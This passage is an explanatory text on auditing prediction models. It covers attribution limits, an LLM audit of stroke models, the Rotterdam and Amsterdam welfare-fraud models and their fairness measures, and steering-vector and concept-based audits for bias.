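An item's contribution to a score depends on the baseline applicant used for comparison. Suppose an applicant has just moved house but meets the lender's other two conditions. The residence item contributes −50 points compared with someone who meets all three conditions, and 0 compared with someone who meets none. Both numbers are correct. Residence still matters when its contribution is 0, because two years at the same address would bring this applicant another 50 points.

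A positive attribution can mislead too. Suppose a model scores people on income alone, the average score is 50 points, and someone earning €30,000 gets 60. The attribution is +10 whether the score rises or falls with income around €30,000, so it doesn't show whether earning more would help.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a variable's attribution may not show how the score changes near a person's value. Their result covers every method that is complete and also "linear", which means that in a purely additive model each variable gets the attribution it would get alone. If the type of model is flexible enough, then for any person, variable and range around that person's value, the score can rise across the range in one model and fall in another, while the method gives the person the same attribution in both. The same holds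 for any other two behaviours in the range, and the shared attribution can be any number. This is possible because the two models can differ outside the range in whatever way produces that number.

An auditor who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell the two apart. With any rule for deciding between "rising" and "falling", the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two cases add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves. This result requires only that the model be flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, and that some of the baseline lie outside the range.

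This is a worst-case theorem, so it doesn't show that attributions usually mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues tested that separately, on networks trained on five tables (one of credit approvals) and three sets of images. They varied a variable to see whether raising it would raise the output, then compared the result with the attribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour close to the case sometimes did much better on the tables. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where all these methods work. But *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated variables, so simplicity alone doesn't rule out the problem.

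The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues offer is to query the model repeatedly. Suppose the score changes by at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ, and can't change faster than L per unit. Then n random queries in that range will reveal the change with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give 92%. The number of queries rises sharply when several variables move together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten variables. That many would be tedious by hand, but a computer can usually run them easily unless the provider limits or charges for queries.

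### Fitting a surrogate

The auditor can also fit a surrogate, a simpler model trained to reproduce the audited model's outputs, and read that. Its fidelity is often given as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between the two models' outputs) / (sum of squared differences between the audited model's outputs and their mean)

A perfect copy scores 1, and giving everyone the average scores 0. This says nothing about whether either model predicts the world well.

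A high R² can hide a serious fault. Suppose a model's log-odds have a variance of 2 across patients, and the model underestimates the log-odds by 1 for a subgroup that makes up 6% of patients. A surrogate that missed this fault but matched the model for everyone else would still have an R² of 0.97. The auditor should therefore also measure fidelity within the groups that matter.

A surrogate can also be accurate for one person but not for others. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to describe small neural networks from their printed weights without running any code. For the larger networks, it resorted to calculating the slopes around one typical patient. The slopes were correct, but some of these surrogates described the whole network less accurately than predicting the average for everyone would, with an R² as low as −0.54.

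### A blinded audit of 32 stroke models

The same two researchers then tested whether Astra could audit realistic models when it was allowed to compute. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used the International Stroke Trial, a public dataset of 19,435 patients from 36 countries. From 25 clinical variables they predicted two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. They trained a logistic regression, an additive model with pair terms, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network for each, which made eight clean models. They then made three faulty copies of every clean model, each with one planted flaw:

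- **Underestimated subgroup:** they lowered the log-odds by 1 for patients who met two or three conditions, such as women with a particular loss of vision.
- **Reversed risk factor:** they turned the effect of an established factor, such as age or drowsiness, into its opposite.
- **Implausible step:** they added or subtracted 1 above an arbitrary cut, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could write and run code, but only to submit invented patients and get predictions back. Astra was told which three kinds of problem to report, but not that any had been planted. A program graded the answers by rules that Liu and Yang had set before the first run.

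Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the evidence amounts to 23 of 24 models, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed effects. One flaw it found changed predictions only for the 1% of patients who were unconscious, but it shifted their predicted odds by a factor of nearly 50.

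A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports was wrong by the study's rules. The comparison favors the script because Liu and Yang knew which flaws to look for, gave it a list of established risk factors and built it on the same measures as the judging program. Astra had to devise its own search, though it was also told the three kinds of problem. The planted flaws were fairly large, and it is unclear how well either would find kinds of flaw that were not specified in advance.

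Astra also reported many other problems. Of its 1,132 reports, the program could check 1,089, and 655 of these (60%) failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. To pass, a reported step had to appear as a jump of at least 0.25 in the average-response curve. A reported subgroup had to differ by at least 0.25 from an additive fit's prediction, and a reported wrong direction had to appear in the factor's average effect. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang went back to the models to find out what the failed reports were describing.

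| Outcome of the check | Steps | Wrong directions | Subgroups | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 378 | 22 | 34 | 434 |
| Failed: present on average, but too small | 409 | 0 | 3 | 412 |
| Failed: true only for some patients | 50 | 29 | 0 | 79 |
| Failed: not found in the model | 84 | 62 | 18 | 164 |

So most of the failed reports had some basis in the model. The 409 small steps all came from the boosted trees and the additive models, whose curves consist of steps, and their median size was 0.15, or about 16% in the odds. Another 79 reports described something that was true for at least 5% of patients but disappeared in the average. Liu and Yang found no basis for the remaining 164 reports, 15% of those checked. This sorting is more lenient than the original rule, because they chose the categories afterwards and set no minimum size for a "real" step.

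The table also shows that some kinds of report were less reliable than others. Of the 113 checkable claims that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction, 62 had no basis in the model. This is the kind of claim that made the pneumonia model famous. Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 runs the first problem it listed did not exist.

Anyone who can query the model can easily check these claims by changing the relevant value in real patients' records so that it crosses the alleged cutoff, then seeing whether the predicted risk jumps. This doesn't require outcome data or the model's weights.

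Access to the weights hardly helped Astra. Liu and Yang also audited the two clean neural networks with the weights loaded, and the surrogates' mean R² was 0.951, compared with 0.947 from queries alone. Two networks are weak evidence, but Liu and Yang's earlier simulations gave similar results. In those simulations, Astra could run code on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and it recovered a planted relationship in all 39 runs, as accurately from queries as from weights. One simulated network had learned from records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen when families take dying patients home. Astra found that group in all six runs, three of them without the weights. It could identify the odd predictions but could not tell that missing death records had caused them.

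For models with a few dozen variables, auditors can recover most of the criteria without inside access if they can submit unlimited queries. The result may be hard to read. Across the 32 stroke models, Astra's surrogates reached a mean R² of 0.976 with a median of 128 terms, while a conventional additive surrogate reached 0.959 with 42.

An accurate description of a model can still be wrong about patients. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight clean models, and Liu and Yang tested them on patients who had joined the trial later. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. Only 103 of the 601 passed the same test on the patients whose records had trained the models. Of those 103, 33% held up in the later patients, about the same share as for an ordinary regression scan after the same check.

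## What did inspection find in the welfare-fraud models of Rotterdam and Amsterdam?

Rotterdam and Amsterdam built models to choose which welfare recipients or applicants to investigate. Such an investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined both models. Rotterdam's used 315 variables, including sex and language, and was far too complicated to read. Amsterdam's used 15, none of them a protected attribute, and its designers chose a type of model that people can read.

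### Rotterdam: what the variable list gave away

From 2017, Rotterdam used a model it had developed with the consultancy Accenture to give its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients risk scores between 0 and 1. Each year it investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. The city stopped using the model in mid-2021, before the reporters published their findings in 2023.

The reporters spent almost two years getting the material from Rotterdam. The city handed over the variable list, the code and eventually the trained model. It refused to release the training data, but it sent a chart of each variable, and the reporters found the actual records in the charts' source code. The records had no names and no labels showing which people had broken the rules.

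About 20 of the variables on the list concerned language, such as how well people spoke Dutch and whether they had met the language requirement for welfare. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent advisory body, considers it indirect discrimination on grounds of origin to select people for checks by language. Anyone who accepts that view can object to these variables from the list alone, without running the model. Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's court of audit, had already warned in *gekleurde technologie* (2021) that a proxy variable for low literacy could bias the results, and that the city had taken too few precautions.

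The list also included caseworkers' opinions, including comments on people's appearance. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), a commission convened by the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit, reviewed the variables in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* and pointed out that the model registered only whether a caseworker had written a note in a free-text field, so praise and a complaint counted the same. An auditor can find this quality failure from the documentation. Another variable had codes for 265 languages, plus a code 0 that applied to many people and that the city admitted it did not understand.

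The city also ranked the variables by importance, and *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) reproduces part of the ranking. On a scale where age scores 100, the number of children scores 10.85, being a woman scores 9.90, and spoken Dutch, in 49th place, scores 3.84. Importance scores don't show whether a variable raises or lowers the risk score. The low rank of spoken Dutch is misleading, because the model could draw on some 20 overlapping language variables.

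### What the reporters learned by running the model

The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, for a total of up to 4,500. The reporters ran flip tests on the whole training dataset instead of trying to read the questions. In each copy of the data, they set one characteristic to the same value for everybody, then compared the scores. They counted a person as flagged if their score was above the cutoff for the top 10% in the original data.

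The reporters changed the language variables together and found that people were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. They also compared two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a woman and one in which everyone was a man. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men.

These tests can give very different results from a comparison of the people actually in the file:

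| Characteristic | People as they are in the file | Only this characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Parent | Over-represented among the flagged by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 (one child) |
| Language requirement not met | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely (compared with having met it 720 days ago) |

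The effect of sex is larger than the gap between women and men because the women in the file also differed from the men in other ways, and on balance those differences lowered their scores:

observed gap (0.01) = effect of sex (almost 0.02) + effect of all other differences (about −0.01)

Lighthouse Reports suggested that the women may have spoken better Dutch, but did not establish this. For parents, by contrast, most of the over-representation came from factors associated with having children, such as having been in a relationship.

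The reporters repeated the tests on synthetic data that imitated the training file. The model flagged men slightly more often than women, but changing a person's sex from male to female still raised the score. An auditor who compared only those flag rates would have concluded that the model disadvantaged men.

The most striking result is that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged. However, the reporters built these profiles from characteristics they already knew would raise or lower the score, so the comparison is between near-extremes. Some of the invented people may also be implausible, such as a 60-year-old with a small child. The reporters limited this problem by identifying more than 130 dependencies between variables, for example that someone who isn't a parent must have zero children.

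### Fifty-two people under 27

Age had the strongest effect. Changing it alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people getting the higher scores. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have contained about 880.

The model's estimate of young people's risk was therefore based on 52 cases. Even if the city had drawn all 52 at random, the share of rule-breakers among them would have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. But the training data combined random checks with anonymous tips and campaigns against particular groups, so the 52 were not all drawn at random. About half the people in the training data had a record of breaking the rules, including by mistake, compared with about 21% in the city's random checks. Neither the variable list nor the flip tests could have revealed any of this.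 The reporters knew about the 52 people only because the city had accidentally disclosed the records.

Without labels, the reporters could not calculate false positive rates or check whether women and men with the same score had broken the rules equally often. They could show that the model rated young people as riskier, but not whether young people in Rotterdam broke the rules more often. Labels would not have fully settled that question, because investigators find more violations in the groups they investigate more. The results also apply only to the version used in 2020 and 2021, although it shared about 70% of its variables with the version from 2017 and 2018.

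Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of variables four times before giving up on the model. The city's code contained a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script.

### Amsterdam: a readable model with 15 variables

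Amsterdam wanted to avoid such problems. Its model, Smart Check, was supposed to take over the first screening of welfare applications and pick out those worth investigating. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model whose curves an auditor can plot and read.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The 15 variables included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. A council of welfare recipients and advocates persuaded the city to use fewer variables, but still opposed the project.

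The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation.

Data protection law prevented Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual records when it analyzed Smart Check. Instead, it designed tests, and Amsterdam ran them and returned totals for each group. This gave the reporters the outcomes they had lacked in Rotterdam, but they had to trust the city's figures. The city also failed to reproduce some of its earlier results exactly, although the differences did not change the overall findings.

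### Four fairness measures in conflict

The first version of Smart Check produced these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants (statistical parity) | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
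| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share, the proportion of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. They were about 70% more likely by the false positive rate, which counts only applicants not worth investigating. The published figures imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were worth investigating, against 47% of the Dutch, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged.

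These unequal shares are also the reason why the measures conflict. If p is the share of a group that is worth investigating, TPR the share of those people whom the model flags, and FDR the false discovery rate, then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × TPR × FDR / (1 − FDR)

For Dutch applicants, p is 0.47, TPR is 0.444 and FDR is 0.396, which gives the false positive rate of 26% in the table. If Amsterdam had achieved the same TPR and FDR for non-Dutch applicants, their false positive rate would have been 43%, because their p would still have been 0.60. If the city had instead equalised the false positive rates at 26%, with the same TPR for both groups, 28% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong, compared with 40% of those on Dutch applicants.

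Under the formula, groups can't have the same TPR, false discovery rate and false positive rate as long as the model makes mistakes and p differs between the groups. Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, which is slightly stronger than the formula implies. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, and if it never flagged anyone wrongly, the false positive rate and the false discovery rate would be zero for every group.

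The 60% and 47% also come from the judgements of city staff. If staff were quicker to consider a foreigner's application suspicious, some of the non-Dutch applicants counted as correctly flagged had done nothing wrong, and the real false positive rate differed from the one in the table.

### The reweighting and the live pilot

By the city's chosen measure, the first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city tried to correct this by reweighting the training data. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the opposite among the other cases. This weakened the link in the training data between the investigation-worthy label and a non-Western nationality or traits correlated with it.

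The adjustment made the false positive shares of the Western and non-Western groups almost equal on the test data, along with those of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still discriminate against women with a migration background even if it treated migrants fairly overall. The figures that the city gave Lighthouse Reports cover one characteristic at a time, so they can't show whether he was right.

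In 2023 the city ran a live pilot for several months with nearly 1,600 applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, whereas the first model had been 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The model also led to more investigations than before, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right applications to investigate. The city announced in late November that it was ending the experiment.

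Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to the training data. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, a far higher share than among real applicants, so the model's threshold for flagging people was probably too low. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed.

Some of the difference may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The 95% interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so there might be no real gap. If the shares were 30% and 36.6%, the same relative difference, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

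### Could someone have found the bias by reading the categories?

Van Schie and colleagues argue that Rotterdam could have discovered the bias before it used its model on anyone. They propose a "category analysis", in which an auditor compares a model's variables with the history of the institution that will use them. In their account, Dutch welfare policy had long treated migrants and single mothers with suspicion. Among other evidence, they cite the historian Chelsea Schields, who traced this attitude to government-funded research in the 1970s on Surinamese and Antillean families. Rotterdam's variables included language, the number of children, the length of relationships and a mother's age when she had her first child. Van Schie and colleagues say these variables together describe the kind of person the city suspected most, a migrant woman who became a mother young and had more children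 than average.

The flip tests largely agree with this description, since poor Dutch, being a woman and having children all raised the score. The court of audit had identified the language problem in April 2021, about two years before the reporters published the results. A category analysis can also catch proxies that a quick review would miss. When Rotterdam revised its list in 2021, it removed sex but kept the mother's age at her first child's birth. If that field is empty for men, as its description suggests, any entry in it marks the person as a woman.

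But van Schie and colleagues wrote their analysis after the reporters had published the test results, so it is hard to know what they would have predicted without them. Some results would have been hard to guess. For example, Turkish speakers were under-represented among the people flagged, as were Dutch speakers. Being single had little effect on the score, but the length of a person's current or last relationship did matter.

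Reviewers can also disagree about the same list. El Aazani and colleagues assessed 17 of Rotterdam's variables and rejected 11, including sex, postcode, low literacy and the number of children. They accepted age, the variable with the strongest effect, and whether a person lived with housemates, which had also raised people's scores. They defend using age partly because cities already exempt people past retirement age from these checks, but that exemption hardly justifies giving a 25-year-old a higher score than a 50-year-old.

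Amsterdam is a harder test for the argument. Van Schie and colleagues criticise Rotterdam for using facts about people's identity instead of their entitlement to welfare. Amsterdam's list of variables is much closer to what they ask for. It includes income, assets and earlier benefits, and leaves out sex, language and children. An auditor might still have been suspicious of the number of addresses. But the first model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, while the reweighted model was harder on Dutch applicants in the pilot. Reweighting changes how much each training case counts but keeps the same variables, so an auditor could not have told from the list which group would be worse off.

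In *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, a bachelor's thesis on Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, Versluis (2025) retrained models of the same general type on synthetic data. Small changes to the inputs or the weighting substantially altered the models' bias.

This doesn't refute van Schie and colleagues, who claim only that reading the categories can expose a bad model, not that it can show a model is good. In Rotterdam, reading the categories would have given enough reason to object to the language variables. Their claim that quantitative audits are often difficult before a city puts a model into service is less convincing. The Rotterdam reporters ran their flip tests on the city's training data, which the city had from the start. The tests were difficult because outsiders struggled to get the files.

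### After the two models

Rotterdam began work on a successor model. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city wanted a readable model so that it could explain each person's score. It planned to train the model only on investigations of people chosen at random, so that the old tips and campaigns would not influence it. In the meantime, it selected people for investigation only at random. By September 2023 the city had paused the project, as Gemeente Rotterdam (2023) told councillors.

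El Aazani and colleagues also recommend continuing random checks alongside any model, because the results show whether the model is biased. Random checks would provide the kind of outcome data that the reporters lacked in Rotterdam. They would still be necessary if the model were readable. Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied an unreadable fraud model that a major Dutch city had used, in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*. They identified five types of hazard and concluded that several major hazards would have remained even if the model had been readable.

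*Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That claim is based on the analysis done before the pilot.

Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers screen applications. The city had earlier tested their decisions for comparison with the first model and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. As of June 2025, it had postponed its promised report on bias in the human process several times.

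## How are the concepts inside a neural network inspected?

Reviewers of Amsterdam's model could question its use of the number of addresses because that variable was on a list of 15. Suppose the lender replaces its card with a language model that takes a written description of each applicant and outputs "good risk" or "bad risk". The model's inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a system that analyzes X-rays, the inputs are the brightness values of pixels. A list of tokens or pixels doesn't help an auditor, because a single word such as "since" or a single pixel is not a reason for a decision.

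Any criteria such a network has must be somewhere in the activations it computes for each input. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) states the usual view for text models, that individual activations don't correspond to evidence a person would recognise. Auditors therefore look for concepts spread over many activations. If a layer has 4,096 activations, each input is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and many methods assume that a concept such as gender is a direction in that space.

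### Measuring sensitivity to a concept

Been Kim and colleagues introduced a method in 2018 that tests whether a network's output depends on such a direction. It requires white-box access and has four steps:

1. Collect examples that express the concept and examples that don't.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Find a direction v that separates the two sets, for example by subtracting one average from the other.
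4. For each case under audit, calculate how fast the output changes as the activations move along v.

The last step is a derivative:

S(x) = lim (λ → 0) [f(h + λv) − f(h)] / λ = ∇f(h) · v

Here h stands for the activations of case x, and f for the rest of the network, which turns them into an output.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the rest of the network computes a risk score of 3h₁ − h₂. Texts about women have average activations of (5, 4) and texts about men (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1. The score's sensitivity to this direction is 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, so moving one unit in the feminine direction adds one point of risk. If the score were 4h₁ − 3h₂, the sensitivity would be 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The activations would still reveal the applicant's gender, but the score would not depend on it.

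The result depends heavily on the examples, because any other consistent difference between the two sets also affects the direction. If most of the texts about women were about nurses, the auditor would be measuring a mixture of gender and occupation. The result also depends on which layer the auditor chooses. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConceptSMILE* that changing the examples or the layer can change the explanation even though the model stays the same.

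### A steering-vector audit in six steps

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) presents a full audit procedure built on this idea. The auditor adds a steering vector, which is a direction like v, to the activations to see how the output changes. The paper's running example is a bank that uses a language model to rate loan applicants.

1. **Determine the context.** The model reads an applicant's financial profile and answers "Good" or "Bad".
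2. **Define the requirement.** The rating must not depend on gender. For other concepts the requirement can be the opposite, for example that better grades should improve an applicant's chances of admission to a university.
3. **Write the test cases.** The auditor turns applicants' records into text and leaves gender neutral or unknown.
4. **Extract the steering vector.** This uses a separate set of texts that express gender to varying degrees.
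5. **Steer.** The auditor removes whatever gender signal a profile already carries, adds the vector at different strengths and records the ratings.
6. **Assess compliance.** The auditor compares the average sensitivity with a threshold.

For step 4, Cyberey and colleagues weight each text by how strongly the model associates it with one gender over the other, so they don't need people to label the texts. Their gender texts are sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect gender stereotypes and traits. Their race texts are sentences in African American Language, a dialect, and in what they call White Mainstream English.

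In step 5 the new activations are

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv, with ρ = (h − h₀) · v̂

where v̂ is the vector scaled to length 1 and h₀ is the average activation of neutral texts. Subtracting ρv̂ moves every case to the same neutral point. The strength λ then runs from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. The slope of a straight line through the eleven results estimates the average S. A model meets the requirement if |S| ≤ ε, and the auditor has to choose ε.

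Cyberey and colleagues tried this on four simulated tasks:

| Task | What the model reads | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | One sentence spoken by the defendant, in one of the two dialects | Convict or acquit; life sentence or death penalty |
| Credit | 1,000 profiles from a German loan dataset, put into words | Good or bad risk |
| University admission | Grades, activities, letters of recommendation and first name | Admit or not |
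| Medicine | A board exam question about a patient | One of four answers |

These were open models from 2024 with seven or eight billion parameters, including versions specialised in law, finance and medicine. They are much less capable than the systems companies now sell.

### Where the internal tests found more

In the credit task, a flip test on the stated gender found that Llama-3.1-8B's average probability of a "Bad" rating differed by less than 1 percentage point between women and men. Steering gave a sensitivity of 5.1 points, with men rated as the worse risks. The finance model rated women as worse risks by 1.1 points in the flip test, but men as worse risks by 3.7 points under steering.

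These figures are in different units. The flip test compares two groups, whereas the sensitivity is a slope per unit of λ on a masculine-to-feminine scale two units long. The length of a unit depends on the texts used to extract and scale the vector, and Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that these texts may not resemble the cases in a real audit. So 5.1 against 0.7 suggests that the flip test missed something, but it doesn't mean that the true bias is seven times larger.

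For admissions and medicine, most models showed differences of less than 1 point with either method. Cyberey and colleagues take this as evidence that steering doesn't find bias everywhere.

The most dramatic result concerns convictions. For Saul-7B, a model specialised in law, switching the defendant's sentence from one dialect to the other changed the conviction rate by 2.9 points, while steering gave 19.7. Cyberey and colleagues then repeated both kinds of test in a different form. They stated the speaker's race in the prompt, and they extracted a second steering vector from texts in which people wrote as members of their own racial group or of another. Positive numbers mean more convictions of black defendants:

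| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | First steering vector | Second steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering is more robust because the two vectors always agree on the direction of the bias, while the two input tests do not always agree. The vectors do agree on direction, but for Saul-7B, using the second vector reduced the estimate from 19.7 to 4.6. They attribute this to the vectors coming from different layers and having different scales. If so, an auditor who had started with the other set of texts would have reported less than a quarter of the effect.

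In the column for stated race, all four models convicted people described as black less often than people described as white, by 6 to 15 points, which is the opposite of what both steering vectors indicate. The models may react differently to the word "black" than to cues that resemble a dialect. Developers train models to avoid open prejudice, and that training can overcorrect. Cyberey and colleagues suggest another reason, that the models often associated a sentence with a different group from the one in its label.

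### Does sensitivity to steering count as discrimination?

When an auditor adds a steering vector while the model processes an applicant's profile, the resulting activations may be a pattern that no text would ever produce, much as a careless flip test can produce an impossible applicant. If the model reacts only to that pattern, it's hard to identify anyone who has been discriminated against.

Cyberey and colleagues reply with another input test. They removed any mention of gender from the same 1,000 credit profiles and added first names. They used US birth records to find how often each name is given to girls. Across the models, this share correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 with the name's position along the steering vector, so the vector tracks something about gender in the world. With only the most strongly gendered names, Llama-3.1-8B rated men worse by 4.3 points, close to the 5.1 points from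 steering. The finance model also rated men worse, by 1.8 points, which agrees with steering but not with the original flip test.

This is good evidence for the credit task, because it shows that real text can trigger the dependence. But including the next most one-sided names as well reduced the gap from 4.3 to 1.3 points. Names may also carry hints about age, class and ethnic origin. The names test covers only credit, so no comparable check supports the 19.7 for convictions, where the most direct input test gave a result in the opposite direction.

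A second objection is that steering might disturb more than gender. To check, Cyberey and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the ratings each other variable accounts for:

Sᵢ = Var(average rating for each value of variable i) / Var(rating)

For Llama-3.1-8B, credit history has a value of 0.33 and length of employment 0.28. Steering changed such values by at most 0.01 for the five most influential variables in each model, whereas adding names changed them by up to 0.07. The vector therefore seems not to affect the recorded variables, but this check can't detect changes in anything the profile doesn't record. A vector drawn from stereotyped sentences may well include traits such as being caring or assertive, and penalising applicants for sounding assertive is different from penalising them for being men, even if men would suffer more from both.

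An average slope can also hide differences between cases. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering works on average, but that its effect varies across samples and is unreliable for many behaviours. An auditor should therefore look at the spread of S(x) as well as its mean.

### How models represent a user's competence

It is also possible to measure a concept in the activations without changing anything. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, a study from August 2026, did this for a user's expertise. They wrote one set of sentences typical of experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and another typical of beginners, and took the difference between the average activations as an expertise vector e. A prompt's expertise score is how far its activations h lie along that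 vector:

E = h · e / ‖e‖

The researchers generated 100 questions for each of 20 occupations and put them to three small open models. After each question they added a remark about the user, for example that she was a woman or that the user had a low income, and sometimes stated the user's occupation too. They then compared the expertise scores with the reading level of the answers, estimated from word length, sentence length and the share of uncommon words. Adding the expertise vector to the activations made the answers more complex, so the vector has some influence on what the models write.

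Some differences were reasonable. Adults got higher expertise scores than children, and in two of the three models graduates got higher scores than people without a degree. Other differences had nothing to do with knowledge. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to users who said they were white or black than to those who said they were Hispanic or Asian. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to users with low incomes and to Hispanic and black users, which is not what one would expect from common prejudice. The reading level of the answers varied with income but hardly with race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour miss some biases. However, they write in the caption of their main chart that there were no significant differences by gender or race, which fits the text only if they mean the reading levels.

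They also asked the models whether to hire 111 IT job candidates whose names indicated gender and race. Subtracting the expertise vector reduced Llama-3-8B's hiring rate from 95% to 41%. For Gemma-2-2B, adding the vector raised the rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. However, the hiring rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

So an auditor would report a bias based on the activations but not based on the decisions. Fuentes and Mueller think that a hidden difference could affect decisions later, for instance after further training or under unusual prompts. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their results also show a problem with inferring a model's criterion from the fact that changing its activations changes its decisions. Llama-3-8B often rejected candidates who had higher expertise scores than those it hired. The model apparently relied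 more on other qualities, such as teamwork, even though an artificial change in the expertise direction could override its decision.

### Networks that must predict through named concepts

Instead of searching a finished network for concepts, developers can build one that has a list. A concept bottleneck model scores each input on concepts that people have named, then makes its prediction from those scores. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, give the example of a model that grades knee X-rays by way of concepts doctors use, such as the space in the joint and bone spurs. The usual procedure is:

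1. People label every training example with the concepts it shows.
2. The first part of the network, f, learns to turn the input x into concept scores.
3. The second part, g, learns to turn the scores into a prediction.
4. In use, a person can read the scores and overwrite a wrong one to see how the prediction changes.

If both parts learn together, training minimises

error of g(f(x)) on the outcome + α × error of f(x) on the concepts

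where α sets how much mistakes about the concepts count. An auditor could review such a model much like a scoring card, provided that the scores contain only what their names suggest.

Concept scores often contain information beyond the concept itself, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the lender's network has to use a score between 0 and 1 for "long residence". It might give long-term residents 0.90 if they are women and 0.91 if they are men, and the second part of the network, which makes the decision from the scores, could learn to use that difference. The auditor would see only "long residence" on the list of concepts and would not know that the decision also depended on sex.

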